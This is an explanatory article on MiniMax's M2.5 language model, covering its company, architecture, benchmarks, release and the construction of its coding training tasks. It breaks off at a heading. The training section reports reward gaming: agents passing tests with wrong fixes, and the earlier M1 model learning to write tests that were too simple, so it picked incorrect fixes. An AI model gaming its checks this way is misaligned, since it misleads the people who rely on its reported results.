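# MiniMax M2.5: the flagship update released before Lunar New Year 2026

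## MiniMax and its M2 models up to January 2026

MiniMax M2.5 is a large language model for programming and office work. MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, released it in February 2026, a few days before Lunar New Year, and published the trained parameters for anyone to download. It followed two models in the same series, M2 in October 2025 and M2.1 in December. M2.5 kept M2's size and design. Between versions, MiniMax mostly changed the later training, in which a model that can already predict text learns to carry out tasks.

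### The company and its listing

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax in 2021 with other former employees of SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company where he had been a vice president. According to Turing Post, the group was planning its exit that December, just as SenseTime prepared to list in Hong Kong. MiniMax makes models for text, speech, music and video. Its consumer products include Talkie, an app for conversations with AI characters, and the video generator Hailuo AI. It also sells developers API access, which lets their programs send requests to its models.

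MiniMax said it served 212 million users in more than 200 countries, TechNode reported in *MiniMax lists in Hong Kong* (2026). In the first nine months of 2025 it had revenue of $53.4 million, 73.1% of it from overseas, and a net loss of $512 million, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Alibaba owned 12.52% of the company and Tencent 2.37%. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery were suing it in California, alleging that Hailuo AI let users generate the studios' copyrighted characters.

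MiniMax's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. The offer price was HK$165, the top of the HK$151 to HK$165 range in its offering notice. The shares opened at HK$235.40 and closed at HK$345, about 109% above the offer price, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026).

RTHK reported that MiniMax raised HK$4.8 billion, while TechNode reported HK$5.54 billion. The share counts in the offering notice account for both figures. MiniMax offered 25.39 million shares at HK$165 each, with an option to enlarge the offering by about 15% before the listing and another to sell up to 15% more in the weeks after it. The total comes to HK$4.82 billion with the first option and HK$5.54 billion with both options in full.

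### Tokens, agents and test scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. M2 has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens. Providers charge by the token, usually more for output than for input. MiniMax priced M2 at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. In *MiniMax M2 & Agent*, the programmer Willison had the model write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. This took 51 input tokens and 4,017 output tokens, and cost a little under half a cent.

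MiniMax released the M2 models with open weights. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, within the terms of its licence. M2's weights take up 230 gigabytes, which Willison noted is small enough for a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude models, which M2 is usually compared with, run only on servers that their makers control or authorise.

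An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop until a task is done. At each step, the model outputs a request, such as a command to run a program or open a file. Ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which is all the text available to the model at that step. The harness also supplies the tools and manages the context. Anthropic's Claude Code is a harness, and people can run other companies' models in it, including M2.

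Most of the scores for the M2 series come from agents on coding tests, and the best known of these tests is SWE-bench Verified. It contains 500 real issues from GitHub, the site where programmers share code and report bugs. For each issue, the agent receives the text and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. The testers then run the project's own tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and pass on a correct repair, check whether the bug is gone. The "pass-to-pass" tests, which already passed on the old code, check whether the edit broke anything else. The agent gets credit for an issue only if both kinds pass, and the score is the percentage of issues solved.

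M2's launch score of 69.4 means it solved about 347 of the 500 issues. For this test, MiniMax removed everything related to git, the system that records a project's history, from the test environments because a project's later history can contain the answer. The agent could see only the code from the time of the issue. With 500 issues, any single score is uncertain by about two points because it depends on which issues happen to be in the test.

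The harness changes the score by more than that. MiniMax ran M2.1 on SWE-bench Verified in three harnesses, and it scored 74.0 in Claude Code, 71.3 in Droid (a commercial coding agent from Factory AI), and 67.0 in mini-swe-agent. The difference between the highest and lowest scores is about 35 issues.

### M2 and M2.1

MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025 and marketed it on its low price. Caixin Global's *MiniMax Unveils M2 Model to Compete on Speed and Cost* (2025) reports MiniMax's argument that the best foreign models were too slow and expensive for widespread use in agents, while cheaper Chinese models often weren't capable enough. An agent may call its model hundreds of times for one task, so the price per token matters far more than it does in a chat. MiniMax said M2 cost 8% as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models, and ran nearly twice as fast.

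M2 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, the highest score for an open-weight model at the time, against 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69 for GPT-5, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. It was also wordy, using 120 million tokens to complete the firm's tests, which reduces the benefit of a low price per token. Willison quotes a caution from Artificial Analysis that M2 might trail other open models such as DeepSeek V3.2 on some general tasks, because its strengths were tool use and following instructions.

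M2.1 followed on 23 December 2025. In its launch post, MiniMax (2025) argued that many earlier models had concentrated on Python, while real systems mix languages. The company had therefore worked on Rust, Java, Go, C++, Kotlin, Objective-C, TypeScript and JavaScript, and on native apps for Android and iOS. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same kind of repair tasks in languages other than Python, the score rose from 56.5 for M2 to 72.5 for M2.1, with Claude Code as the harness for both. On a test of building iOS apps from scratch, which MiniMax wrote itself, the score rose from 39.5 to 88.0.

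The headline improvement on SWE-bench Verified, from 69.4 for M2 to 74.0 for M2.1, is harder to interpret because the two scores come from different harnesses. MiniMax measured M2.1 in Claude Code, while M2's score dates from its launch, when MiniMax used OpenHands with a limit of 100 steps. The improvement was real, since M2.1 also scored higher when both models ran in the same harness, but its size varied from 3.2 points in Droid (71.3 against 68.1) to 6.0 points in mini-swe-agent (67.0 against 61.0).

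MiniMax advertised a feature called "Digital Employee" for office work. M2.1 receives web pages as text and issues mouse clicks and keystrokes as text commands, so it can operate office software without seeing the screen. In one demonstration, it collects colleagues' equipment requests from a messaging program, looks up prices on the company's internal server and checks the total against the department's budget. Toolathlon, a test closer to this kind of work, has agents complete long tasks across many applications. M2.1 scored 43.5 on it, up from M2's 16.7. MiniMax also reported shorter answers and lower token use, a response to M2's most obvious fault. A few scores fell, including the one on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, which dropped from 83 for M2 to 81 for M2.1.

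### The architecture

MiniMax describes the design of the series in its technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). M2 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, with 62 layers. Each token enters as a list of 3,072 numbers, which each layer revises in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward stage processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

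Most of M2's parameters are in its feed-forward stage, which is a mixture of experts: it is divided into many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters in total and uses 9.8 billion, about 4%, on each token. All 229.9 billion have to be held in memory, but the computation per token is close to that of a model with 10 billion parameters. MiniMax argued that M2 could run agents cheaply because it uses such a small share of its parameters on each token.

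Each of the model's 62 layers has its own set of 256 experts and selects eight of them for each token. A small component called the router uses the token's list of numbers to compute a raw score for each expert. A sigmoid function converts each score to a value between 0 and 1, and the router then adds an adjustment, or bias, specific to that expert. The eight experts with the highest totals process the token, and the layer combines their outputs into one.

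The usual alternative to the sigmoid is softmax, a function that makes the scores of all experts add up to 1, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. If two experts suit a token equally well and both have a raw score of 4, a softmax over the two gives each 0.5, as it would if both were equally poor matches. The sigmoid gives each 0.98. MiniMax found that scoring each expert independently made the routing change more smoothly during training.

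The biases counter a router's tendency to send a large share of tokens to a few experts, which leaves the chips that hold the other experts idle. Designers commonly discourage uneven use by adding a penalty to the training objective, but the penalty competes with the objective of predicting text well. In M2, training adjusts the biases along with the other parameters, so MiniMax could make the penalty much smaller.

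M2 uses many small experts, a design MiniMax tested on a model with 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, trained on 500 billion tokens. One version had 32 experts and used two per token. The other had 128 experts a quarter of the size and used eight, so computation stayed the same. Choosing eight experts out of 128 allows about 1.4 trillion combinations, compared with 496 for two out of 32. The version with small experts scored 24.1 against 19.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.5 against 29.7 on HumanEval, a short programming test. On MMLU, which tests general knowledge, it led by only 0.4 points. It scored higher on all five tests, but the model was much smaller than M2 and was trained on a small fraction of M2's data.

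MiniMax trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens. The main phase covered the first 19.9 trillion, with extra weight on code, mathematics and science. Over the remaining 9.3 trillion, MiniMax mixed in higher-quality text and extended the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, from 8,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 192,000. For the long examples, it used long PDFs, code files joined end to end and groups of documents on related subjects.

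M2 also uses multi-token prediction to generate text faster. A language model normally produces one token per pass through all its layers. On most hardware, the slow part of a pass is fetching the parameters from memory, so checking several tokens in one pass takes little longer than producing one. M2 has three small extra modules that predict the next three tokens, and the main model checks all three in one pass by computing its own token at each position. Suppose the modules propose "range", "(" and "len", and the main model produces the same first two tokens but "n" as the third. M2 then keeps the first two and replaces "len" with "n", which makes three tokens from one pass. Because the main model checks every token, the accuracy of the predictions affects the speed but not the quality of the text.

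For most of pre-training, the model had only one such module. It was meant partly to improve the model itself, because predicting further ahead gives a richer training signal. In the same small-scale experiment, the module raised the MATH score from 19.6 to 21.3. MiniMax describes the benefit as consistent, though the MMLU score barely changed, from 39.8 to 39.7. MiniMax added the other two modules late in training and initialized them with copies of the main model's weights, because randomly initialized modules made the main model temporarily worse.

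### The return to full attention

In full attention, every token draws on every earlier token in the context, which is thorough but takes a lot of computation. A context of 100,000 tokens contains about 5 billion pairs of tokens to compare, and one of 200,000 contains about 20 billion, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Agents build up long contexts because every file they open and every test log they produce stays in the context.

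MiniMax had been known for avoiding this growth in computation. Its model MiniMax-Text-01, from January 2025, used "Lightning Attention" in most layers, a form of linear attention that folds earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size, so computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. MiniMax-M1, from June 2025, had a similar hybrid design and accepted a million tokens. M2 instead uses full attention in all 62 layers, and its context window is about a fifth as long as M1's. It still saves memory by having the 48 sets of queries in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, which the queries look up. This makes the stored record of past tokens a sixth of the size it would be if every query set had its own keys and values.

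After enough users asked about the reversal, Sun, MiniMax's head of pre-training, explained it publicly in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The main difficulty, Sun wrote, was measuring what a more efficient design loses. When MiniMax developed Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. At larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model must connect several facts. The team devised a substitute measure for that weakness and improved the hybrid until it matched full attention on that measure. But Sun could not be sure that the measure would still track real performance in a bigger model, or that the hybrid had no other undiscovered weaknesses.

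Sun's other reason was practical. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding when numbers are stored at low precision to save memory. It also lacked good support for reusing computation on text the model has already processed, and nobody had settled how to combine it with drafting several tokens at once. In theory, linear attention starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens. A company serving customers would not see that saving until someone solved these problems, which Sun expected to happen.

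MiniMax tried another shortcut for M2, sliding-window attention, in which a token draws only on a fixed length of the most recent text. In a hybrid, some of the attention stays full, so the model can still use distant information. MiniMax converted M2-sized models to several of these hybrids, trained them further on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and compared them with full attention. The table shows some of the results. In the table, "fine-tuning" means the stage where a model learns from worked examples of tasks.

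| Test | Stage | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Pre-training | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Pre-training | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER CWE, 32K tokens | Pre-training | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER CWE, 128K tokens | Pre-training | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, Kalamang to English | Pre-training | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fine-tuning | 54.7 | 50.2 |
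| τ²-Bench, telecom | Fine-tuning | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | Fine-tuning | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Fine-tuning | 58.0 | 63.0 |

The two RULER rows are the most informative. In CWE (common words extraction), the model gets a long list of words and has to name the most frequent ones, which requires keeping track of the whole list. The designs tie at 32,000 tokens, but the hybrid is 18 points behind at 128,000. The hybrid also does much worse on MTOB, where the model gets a grammar book of Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, in its context and has to translate. MMLU and MATH have short questions, and anyone who had looked only at those would have concluded that the hybrid performed just as well with less compute.

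The agent tests are more mixed. Full attention led by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 11.5 on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. On the retail part of the same test the hybrid was ahead by 5.2, and on xbench-DeepSearch, a test of web research, by 5.0. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, full attention was ahead by 53.4 to 51.5, but MiniMax used only 103 of the questions, so the lead comes to two of them. MiniMax's reading is that the hybrids did as well or better on short tasks and clearly worse once the context passed 32,000 tokens. The RULER results support that better than the agent scores do. (The SWE-bench figures here are well below M2's 69.4 because these versions had not gone through reinforcement learning, the last stage of training.)

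The result may not apply to models trained with sliding windows from the start, because MiniMax converted models that had already learned with full attention. Sun thinks that a model forms certain attention patterns early in pre-training, including those that retrieve a specific item from far back in the text, and that later training can hardly change them. A model that used sliding windows from the start might form different patterns, and Sun suggested studying OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma on this point. People online nonetheless took the post to mean that efficient attention was dead. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025) objected that MiniMax had not claimed this, though tscholak had an interest in the answer as a member of a team committed to hybrid designs. M2.5 kept the full attention MiniMax had chosen in 2025, but the company returned to a sparse form of attention for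 M3, the successor to the M2 series, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

### Interleaved thinking

Reasoning models produce working text before they answer. An agent alternates between the model and its tools, so its designers have to decide when the model reasons and whether to keep that reasoning afterwards. M2 produces new reasoning before each tool call, and all its earlier reasoning stays in the context. MiniMax calls this interleaved thinking.

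An agent might be asked to fix a program that shows meeting times an hour late. In the first turn, the model's reasoning includes two possible sources of the bug, the code that reads dates and the code that displays them. It also includes a requirement from the issue text that the fix work on an old version of Python. The model then calls a tool to open the date-reading file. In the second turn, it finds that this file handles time zones correctly, so it opens the display file. In the third turn, it finds a line there that adds the summer-time hour twice. The obvious fix would use a library that the old Python version lacks, so the model writes a different fix.

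Now suppose the harness deletes the reasoning after every turn. At the third turn the context still holds the issue, both files and the record of the two tool calls. The conclusion that the first file is sound has gone, and so has the note about the Python version. The model has to work both out again from the raw material, and it may get them wrong or skip them. In MiniMax's notation, the history H after turn t normally grows by the reasoning r, the action a and the tool's output o:

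Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ [rₜ, aₜ] ⊕ [oₜ]

where ⊕ means "append". With deletion, rₜ drops out of the formula. Keeping it has a price, since the old reasoning takes up room in the context window and the user pays for it again as input at every later step.

Many users were deleting the earlier reasoning without knowing it. OpenAI's Chat Completions, one of the most widely used interfaces, had no way to send reasoning back to a model, and many programs written for other interfaces also left it out. In its post *Aligning to What?*, MiniMax blamed this for much of the disappointing performance that people reported. A reader asked in reply whether it explained why M2's answers got worse after the first round in a chat program. On 3 November 2025, a week after the launch, MiniMax (2025) published scores for M2 with the earlier reasoning kept and with it removed.

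| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (assistant questions) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xbench-DeepSearch (web research) | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

The loss from removing the agent's reasoning is large in customer service and web search, where much of what the agent has established is recorded only in that reasoning. The loss is small in code repair, about the size of the uncertainty on a single SWE-bench score, probably because the edited files and test results still show the agent's progress.

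This fits poorly with MiniMax's 2026 technical report, which describes the same experiment without figures and reports particularly large gains in software engineering and deep search. Raschka repeats that description in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* and finds it intuitive, since a long run is full of partial conclusions and rejected ideas. The only numbers MiniMax has given support the description for search, but they show the smallest gain of the five for code. The description could still be right about code if a later model in the series behaved differently from M2.

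The experiment also tests only how M2 performs without its earlier reasoning, not whether interleaved thinking is the better design. MiniMax had trained M2 on examples that always included the earlier reasoning, so removing it put the model in a situation it hadn't been trained for. A model trained without earlier reasoning might have lost less. The distinction hardly matters to someone running M2, and MiniMax instructs users to send the reasoning back exactly as the model produced it.

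## What was reported before the holiday and what was released

### The newspaper report and the name "M2.2"

Around the start of February 2026, Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* reported that MiniMax and Zhipu AI would update their flagship models within two weeks. Zhipu is a Beijing company that had also listed in Hong Kong in January. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, Zhipu was working on GLM-5 and MiniMax was preparing M2.2, "which focuses on parallel programming capabilities". The newspaper may have worded this description differently.

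Parallel programming usually means writing a program whose parts run at the same time on several processors. MiniMax made no claim about this at launch. The word "parallel" appears only once in its launch post, for parallel tool calling, in which an agent sends several independent requests to its tools at once. The newspaper may have meant that, or several agents working on code side by side, but the summary is too short to tell.

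MiniMax named the model it released M2.5. The launch post lists M2, M2.1 and M2.5 as the releases since late October, and it doesn't mention an M2.2 or explain the number. M2.2 could have been an earlier name for M2.5, a version that MiniMax never released, or a mistake in the reporting. MiniMax skipped a number again in March, when M2.7 followed M2.5. M2.5 kept M2's design, so the jump from 2.1 to 2.5 didn't mark a new one.

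The newspaper was right about most of the rest. Both companies released their models within about two weeks, and Zhipu called its model GLM-5. The newspaper had also reported that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models had drawn wide attention a year earlier, would release only a minor upgrade before the holiday because its next flagship, a trillion-parameter model, needed more training. DeepSeek did not release that flagship before the holiday.

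### The release, 11 to 13 February

According to GMT8 Press, the *Science and Technology Board Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper, reported before the launch that MiniMax was testing M2.5 in the overseas version of its agent product, MiniMax Agent. Reuters reported that Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February, and the investing platform Longport reported that MiniMax launched M2.5 that evening. MiniMax published its announcement on 12 February and the model's weights on 13 February. China's public holiday began on 15 February, two days before Lunar New Year's Day.

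Accounts of the release give different dates because they refer to different steps. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* gives 12 February, the date on the announcement and the day MiniMax created the model's repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. The licence file in that repository gives 13 February as the release date. Shah (2026), in *MiniMax unveils M2.5 model to rival Anthropic, OpenAI*, wrote on 13 February that MiniMax still intended to publish the weights, and AI Insight Log, in *Open-Source MiniMax M2.5 Hits New Year Eve*, dates the open release to that day. MiniMax could have created the repository on 12 February before opening it to the public.

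In the announcement, MiniMax presented M2.5 as a model for paid work in programming, web research and office documents. The company had trained it in 13 programming languages, on bug fixes and on whole projects from first design to final review. MiniMax also reported that during training, M2.5 began planning a project's features, structure and interface before writing any code. For office work, the company had hired or consulted people from finance, law and the social sciences, who set tasks and helped define good results. Shah noted that MiniMax did not disclose which chips it had used for training.

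### Why so many companies released before the holiday

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became famous worldwide during the Spring Festival, the Lunar New Year holiday, in early 2025 after releasing a cheap open-weight model that performed close to the best American ones. The Express Tribune's *Chinese AI rivals intensify competition as DeepSeek prepares new model launch* credits that success with pushing low-cost open models to the forefront of Chinese AI. A year later, other companies wanted the same attention and expected DeepSeek to try again. The news site The Information had reported that DeepSeek would soon launch a new model, V4, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI models festoon Spring Festival a year after DeepSeek shock* (2026). A company that waited until after the holiday risked releasing a model that V4 had already surpassed.

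Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in late January. Zhipu's GLM-5 and MiniMax's M2.5 came out in the week before the holiday, ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 in mid-February, and Alibaba released Qwen3.5 on 16 February, the day before New Year. People in the industry called the run of releases a "war of the AI gods", according to the Hong Kong financial news site Finet. The companies had hurried to get ahead of DeepSeek's V4, which did not appear before the holiday.

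The holiday is also a good time to win new users. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on coupons for people who shopped through its Qwen app, and reported more than 120 million orders between 6 and 11 February, according to Malay Mail (2026). That motive fits a consumer chatbot better than M2.5, which MiniMax aimed at programmers and office workers, many of whom would be on holiday. MiniMax also had new shareholders to impress. After the release its shares closed 15.7% higher at HK$680, The Decoder reported, about four times the January offer price. They rose 25% on 16 February, according to China Daily (2026), which linked the recent gains at both MiniMax and Zhipu to their model upgrades. MiniMax did not explain the date in its announcement, so all of these motives are inferred from what the industry was doing.

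### The versions and the Agent product

MiniMax offered M2.5 through its API in two versions, which it described as equally capable. The standard version produces about 50 tokens per second, while M2.5-Lightning produces about 100 and costs twice as much per token. Programmers could also use M2.5 through a subscription called the Coding Plan. Zhipu had started calling its subscriptions "coding plans" in December. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026) takes the marketing of both companies' models as a sign that Chinese labs were moving from chatbots to agents that do paid work.

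MiniMax Agent is for people who want finished work without writing code to call the model. It runs M2.5 with "Office Skills", MiniMax's name for standard procedures for handling Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. In "MAX" mode, the agent loads the right Skill for the file type. Users can combine a Skill with their own working methods to make a reusable "Expert". A bank, for example, could combine the Excel Skill with its own rules for building financial models, and the agent would build new models by those rules and check them. MiniMax said users had already created more than 10,000 Experts, but did not say how many are in regular use.

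MiniMax built the Skills into the Agent product, and the downloadable weights contain only the language model. Someone who runs M2.5 at home and asks for a formatted report may therefore get a worse document than a MiniMax Agent user, even though both use the same model.

### The weights and the licence

MiniMax published the weights on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site. The download is about as large as M2's, and the context window is the same length. MiniMax also published guides to running the model with four free programs, including vLLM and SGLang, which can serve it to many users at once.

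The instructions include MiniMax's recommended settings for choosing each token, which the software picks at random according to the model's probabilities. A "top-k" of 40 limits the choice to the 40 most likely tokens, and a "top-p" of 0.95 narrows it further to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A "temperature" of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower one would favour the most likely tokens more strongly. Because the choice is still partly random, M2.5 can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. For its main coding tests, MiniMax averaged the scores of four runs.

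The licence is a modified version of the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice with it. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax added a condition requiring commercial users to "prominently display" the name "MiniMax M2.5" in the interface of their product or service. The condition also covers customised versions. For example, a company that trained M2.5 further on legal documents and sold the result as a research assistant for lawyers would have to display the name in the assistant's interface.

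This could be a serious drawback for a company that wants to sell an assistant under its own brand. The condition is worded for products with a user interface, so it is less clear what it requires of a product that runs M2.5 in the background, such as a service that sorts invoices overnight. Still, the licence allows commercial use without asking MiniMax first. According to SemiAnalysis, M2.7's licence, a month later, required written permission for commercial use.

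People can train M2.5 further using its weights, but they cannot repeat the training that produced it because the weights don't include the training data or the training software. Many reports called M2.5 "open source", a term that can suggest outsiders have everything they need to rebuild a program.

### The claims about MiniMax's own use

MiniMax ended the announcement by saying that M2.5 autonomously completed 30% of the company's tasks, in departments including research, product development, sales, human resources and finance. It also said the model generated 80% of newly committed code, meaning changes recorded in a project's history. These figures suggest that M2.5 was already doing a large share of the company's work, but MiniMax did not explain how it calculated them.

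The first figure depends on what counts as a task. For example, an employee might have ten tasks, of which three are one-minute lookups and seven take two hours each. An agent could complete 30% of them and save three minutes by doing the lookups, or six hours by doing three of the long tasks. MiniMax also didn't define "autonomously". It could mean that nobody touched the work, or that the agent worked alone and an employee then checked and corrected the result.

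The 80% figure has a similar problem, since MiniMax might have counted lines, files or commits. If an engineer writes 200 lines of a payment system and M2.5 writes 800 lines of tests for it, the model has written 80% of the lines but none of the payment system. The figure also doesn't show how much of the model's code engineers rewrote before committing it, or how much they later deleted. A high share of generated code could come with a large gain in productivity, or with a small one if engineers spent the time they saved reviewing it.

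MiniMax didn't say what period the figures cover. Olive Song, an engineer at the company, said on the ThursdAI podcast that training had taken two months, according to VentureBeat. MiniMax had released M2.1 only seven weeks before M2.5, so the finished model could have been in use across the company for a few weeks at most. The figures may include work by unfinished versions, or cover a short period when staff were trying out a new tool.

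The claims also changed as others repeated them. VentureBeat left out the word "autonomously" when it wrote that M2.5 completed 30% of all tasks at MiniMax's headquarters. Shah credited the 30% to MiniMax Agent, which would make it partly a result of the Skills and other software around the model. MiniMax itself credits M2.5, although the model needs some kind of harness to complete any task.

Even if both figures are accurate, other companies shouldn't expect the same results. MiniMax wrote in the same announcement that it had turned most of its own tasks and workspaces into training environments for the model. It had therefore trained M2.5 on work much like the work it then gave the model, with the company's own tools and procedures. M2.5 would not have had this kind of training for the work of a law firm or carmaker that downloaded the weights.

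## How the training tasks were built

MiniMax trained M2.5 in more than 200,000 coding environments, according to its launch post. An environment consists of a task, the files and software needed to attempt it, and a way to score the result. MiniMax used such tasks for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, a model attempts each task several times, and MiniMax keeps the runs that pass as worked examples, a method called rejection sampling. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks during training, and the score becomes its reward. Scoring has to be accurate at both stages because the model learns from any bad work that passes.

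*The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes the training tasks for all models from M2 to M2.7 together and rarely says which methods apply to M2.5. Much of the process is older than M2.5, since MiniMax had described it in two January posts about M2.1.

### From a pull request to a task

A pull request is a proposed change to a project on GitHub. It contains the edited code, usually a description of the problem, and sometimes new tests. MiniMax collected pull requests from public projects whose licences allow reuse, and kept the accepted ones that included relevant tests.

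To run the tests, MiniMax needs a working copy of the project as it was at the time. An agent tries to build one in a Docker container, a sealed package that holds the code and the software it depends on. The agent writes a build script, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. MiniMax's *M2.1* (2026) reports that this fails more often outside Python. A Java project may need a particular version of Java, a build tool and many outside libraries, and a mistake in any of them can stop the build. Most Python projects run their tests with pytest, but JavaScript projects may use Jest, Mocha or Vitest, so MiniMax had to write separate code to run each one and read its results. Where the agent kept failing, MiniMax's engineers added their own knowledge of the language to its instructions.

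MiniMax then labels each pull request by type, because a bug fix needs a different check from a new feature. For a bug fix, it looks for fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, the same two kinds that SWE-bench Verified uses. For a new feature, the tests often call functions that didn't exist before, so their failure on the old code means little. MiniMax instead confirms that the developers' own code passes the newly added tests. For a change meant to make a program faster, it looks for tests that pass both before and after the change but show a clear, stable difference in speed.

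Next, a model compares the description with the tests. Developers write pull requests for colleagues who know the project, and may leave out something that the tests require. Suppose the description asks for "a way to export to a spreadsheet", but the tests call a function named "export_csv". An agent could write a working export function under another name and still fail. Here, the model adds the missing detail to the description.

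### An example of a bug fix

Suppose a user of a program that splits restaurant bills reports that when three people split $10.00, their shares add up to only $9.99. The program rounds each share down to $3.33. The developers fix this by handing out the leftover cents one at a time, which gives $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. They also add a test that the three shares add up to $10.00, which is the fail-to-pass test. The pass-to-pass test is an older one that already passed, and it checks that $9.00 split three ways gives $3.00 each.

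MiniMax first confirms that the developers' fix passes both tests. The agent then gets the description and the old code. It might add a cent to the first share every time. The shares of $10.00 would then add up, so the fail-to-pass test would pass, but the first person's share of a $9.00 bill would become $3.01 and the pass-to-pass test would fail. Without that second test, the agent would earn the reward for a fix that overcharges someone whenever a bill divides evenly. The fail-to-pass test is also needed because the agent could otherwise earn the reward by changing nothing.

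Even together, the two tests can miss a bad fix. If the agent adds a cent to the first share only when the bill doesn't divide evenly, both tests pass. But splitting $11.00 three ways leaves two cents over, and the program still loses one. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls this kind of weakness a semantic blind spot, where tests accept behaviour that is correct only on the surface.

### Several tasks from one pull request

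MiniMax can get more tasks out of each pull request by adding further bugs to the code or by merging neighbouring changes so that the agent has to make several related repairs. It compares the merging to *SWE-smith* (2025), which makes training tasks in several ways. In one, a model undoes a real pull request to put the old bug back, at an estimated cost of about five and a half cents per task.

A bug fix can also become a test-writing task. The agent has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so a test that always passes earns no reward. MiniMax had reason to care about this skill. In one set-up, its earlier model M1 wrote several fixes for a bug and then chose among them using tests it had also written. MiniMax had designed the reward for test writing badly, and M1 learned to write tests that were too simple, so it chose many incorrect fixes.

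In code-review tasks, the agent reads a change and reports defects without running anything. A second model checks the answer, and MiniMax calls these tasks only "approximately verifiable".

By 22 January 2026, MiniMax had more than 10,000 runnable pull requests and more than 140,000 tasks, or about 14 tasks per pull request. MiniMax doesn't explain in the launch post how it counted M2.5's 200,000 environments. It had already claimed over 100,000 for M2.1, far more than its number of runnable pull requests, so it probably counts each task as a separate environment. At 14 tasks per pull request, 200,000 environments would come from about 14,000 pull requests, which is still a large collection but less varied than 200,000 separate problems.

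### Whole applications

A request to build an application from scratch has no original fix and no existing tests. MiniMax's specialists in web, server and phone software write templates for these requests. Each template specifies the technologies to use, some constraints and a realistic purpose. A model combines the templates with randomly chosen details to produce many specific requests. MiniMax removes near-duplicates, and a model rejects requests that are vague or unrealistic, or that combine incompatible technologies.

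After an agent has written the application, a second agent installs it and tries it out. For a recipe website, the check would go roughly as follows:

1. **Execution.** The verifying agent checks that the website builds, that its server starts, and that the page loads without errors. If any of this fails, MiniMax discards the run.
2. **Interaction.** The agent controls a browser through a tool called Playwright. It adds a recipe, presses "Save" and looks for the recipe in the list.
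3. **Appearance.** The agent judges the layout, the colours and whether the important things stand out, using criteria from the specialists.

The agent has to give evidence for every pass or fail, and the overall pass rate decides whether MiniMax keeps the run. A button that does nothing looks the same in a screenshot as one that works, so using the program finds faults that a model would miss from pictures alone. The third step depends partly on taste, and MiniMax says it focused on criteria that different judges tend to agree on.

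MiniMax scores its own application benchmark, VIBE, in the same three steps, so a model trained to score well with this kind of verifier may do better on VIBE than with human users.

### Where the habit of writing specifications may come from

The specialists also write system prompts for these tasks, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. For example, MiniMax's early models put the same kind of gradient background on many websites, so the specialists wrote design guidelines against it. The prompts also encourage the model to write a specification before any code, keep a to-do list and test its own work.

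MiniMax uses a method it calls prompt distillation. The model produces example runs with the full prompt, and MiniMax then removes parts of that prompt before training on the runs. An example might contain only a request for a recipe website, followed by a run that begins with a specification. The model learns to write the specification first without being told to.

This may explain the claim in M2.5's launch post that the model's tendency to write specifications "emerged during training". If M2.5's training included these examples, MiniMax taught it to write specifications, and the model didn't come up with the habit by itself, as the phrase could suggest. The technical report doesn't specifically link the prompts to M2.5, and reinforcement learning could also have strengthened the habit if planned applications passed more checks. MiniMax hasn't published a comparison with a model trained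 without the examples, which would help separate the two explanations.

### Terminal tasks

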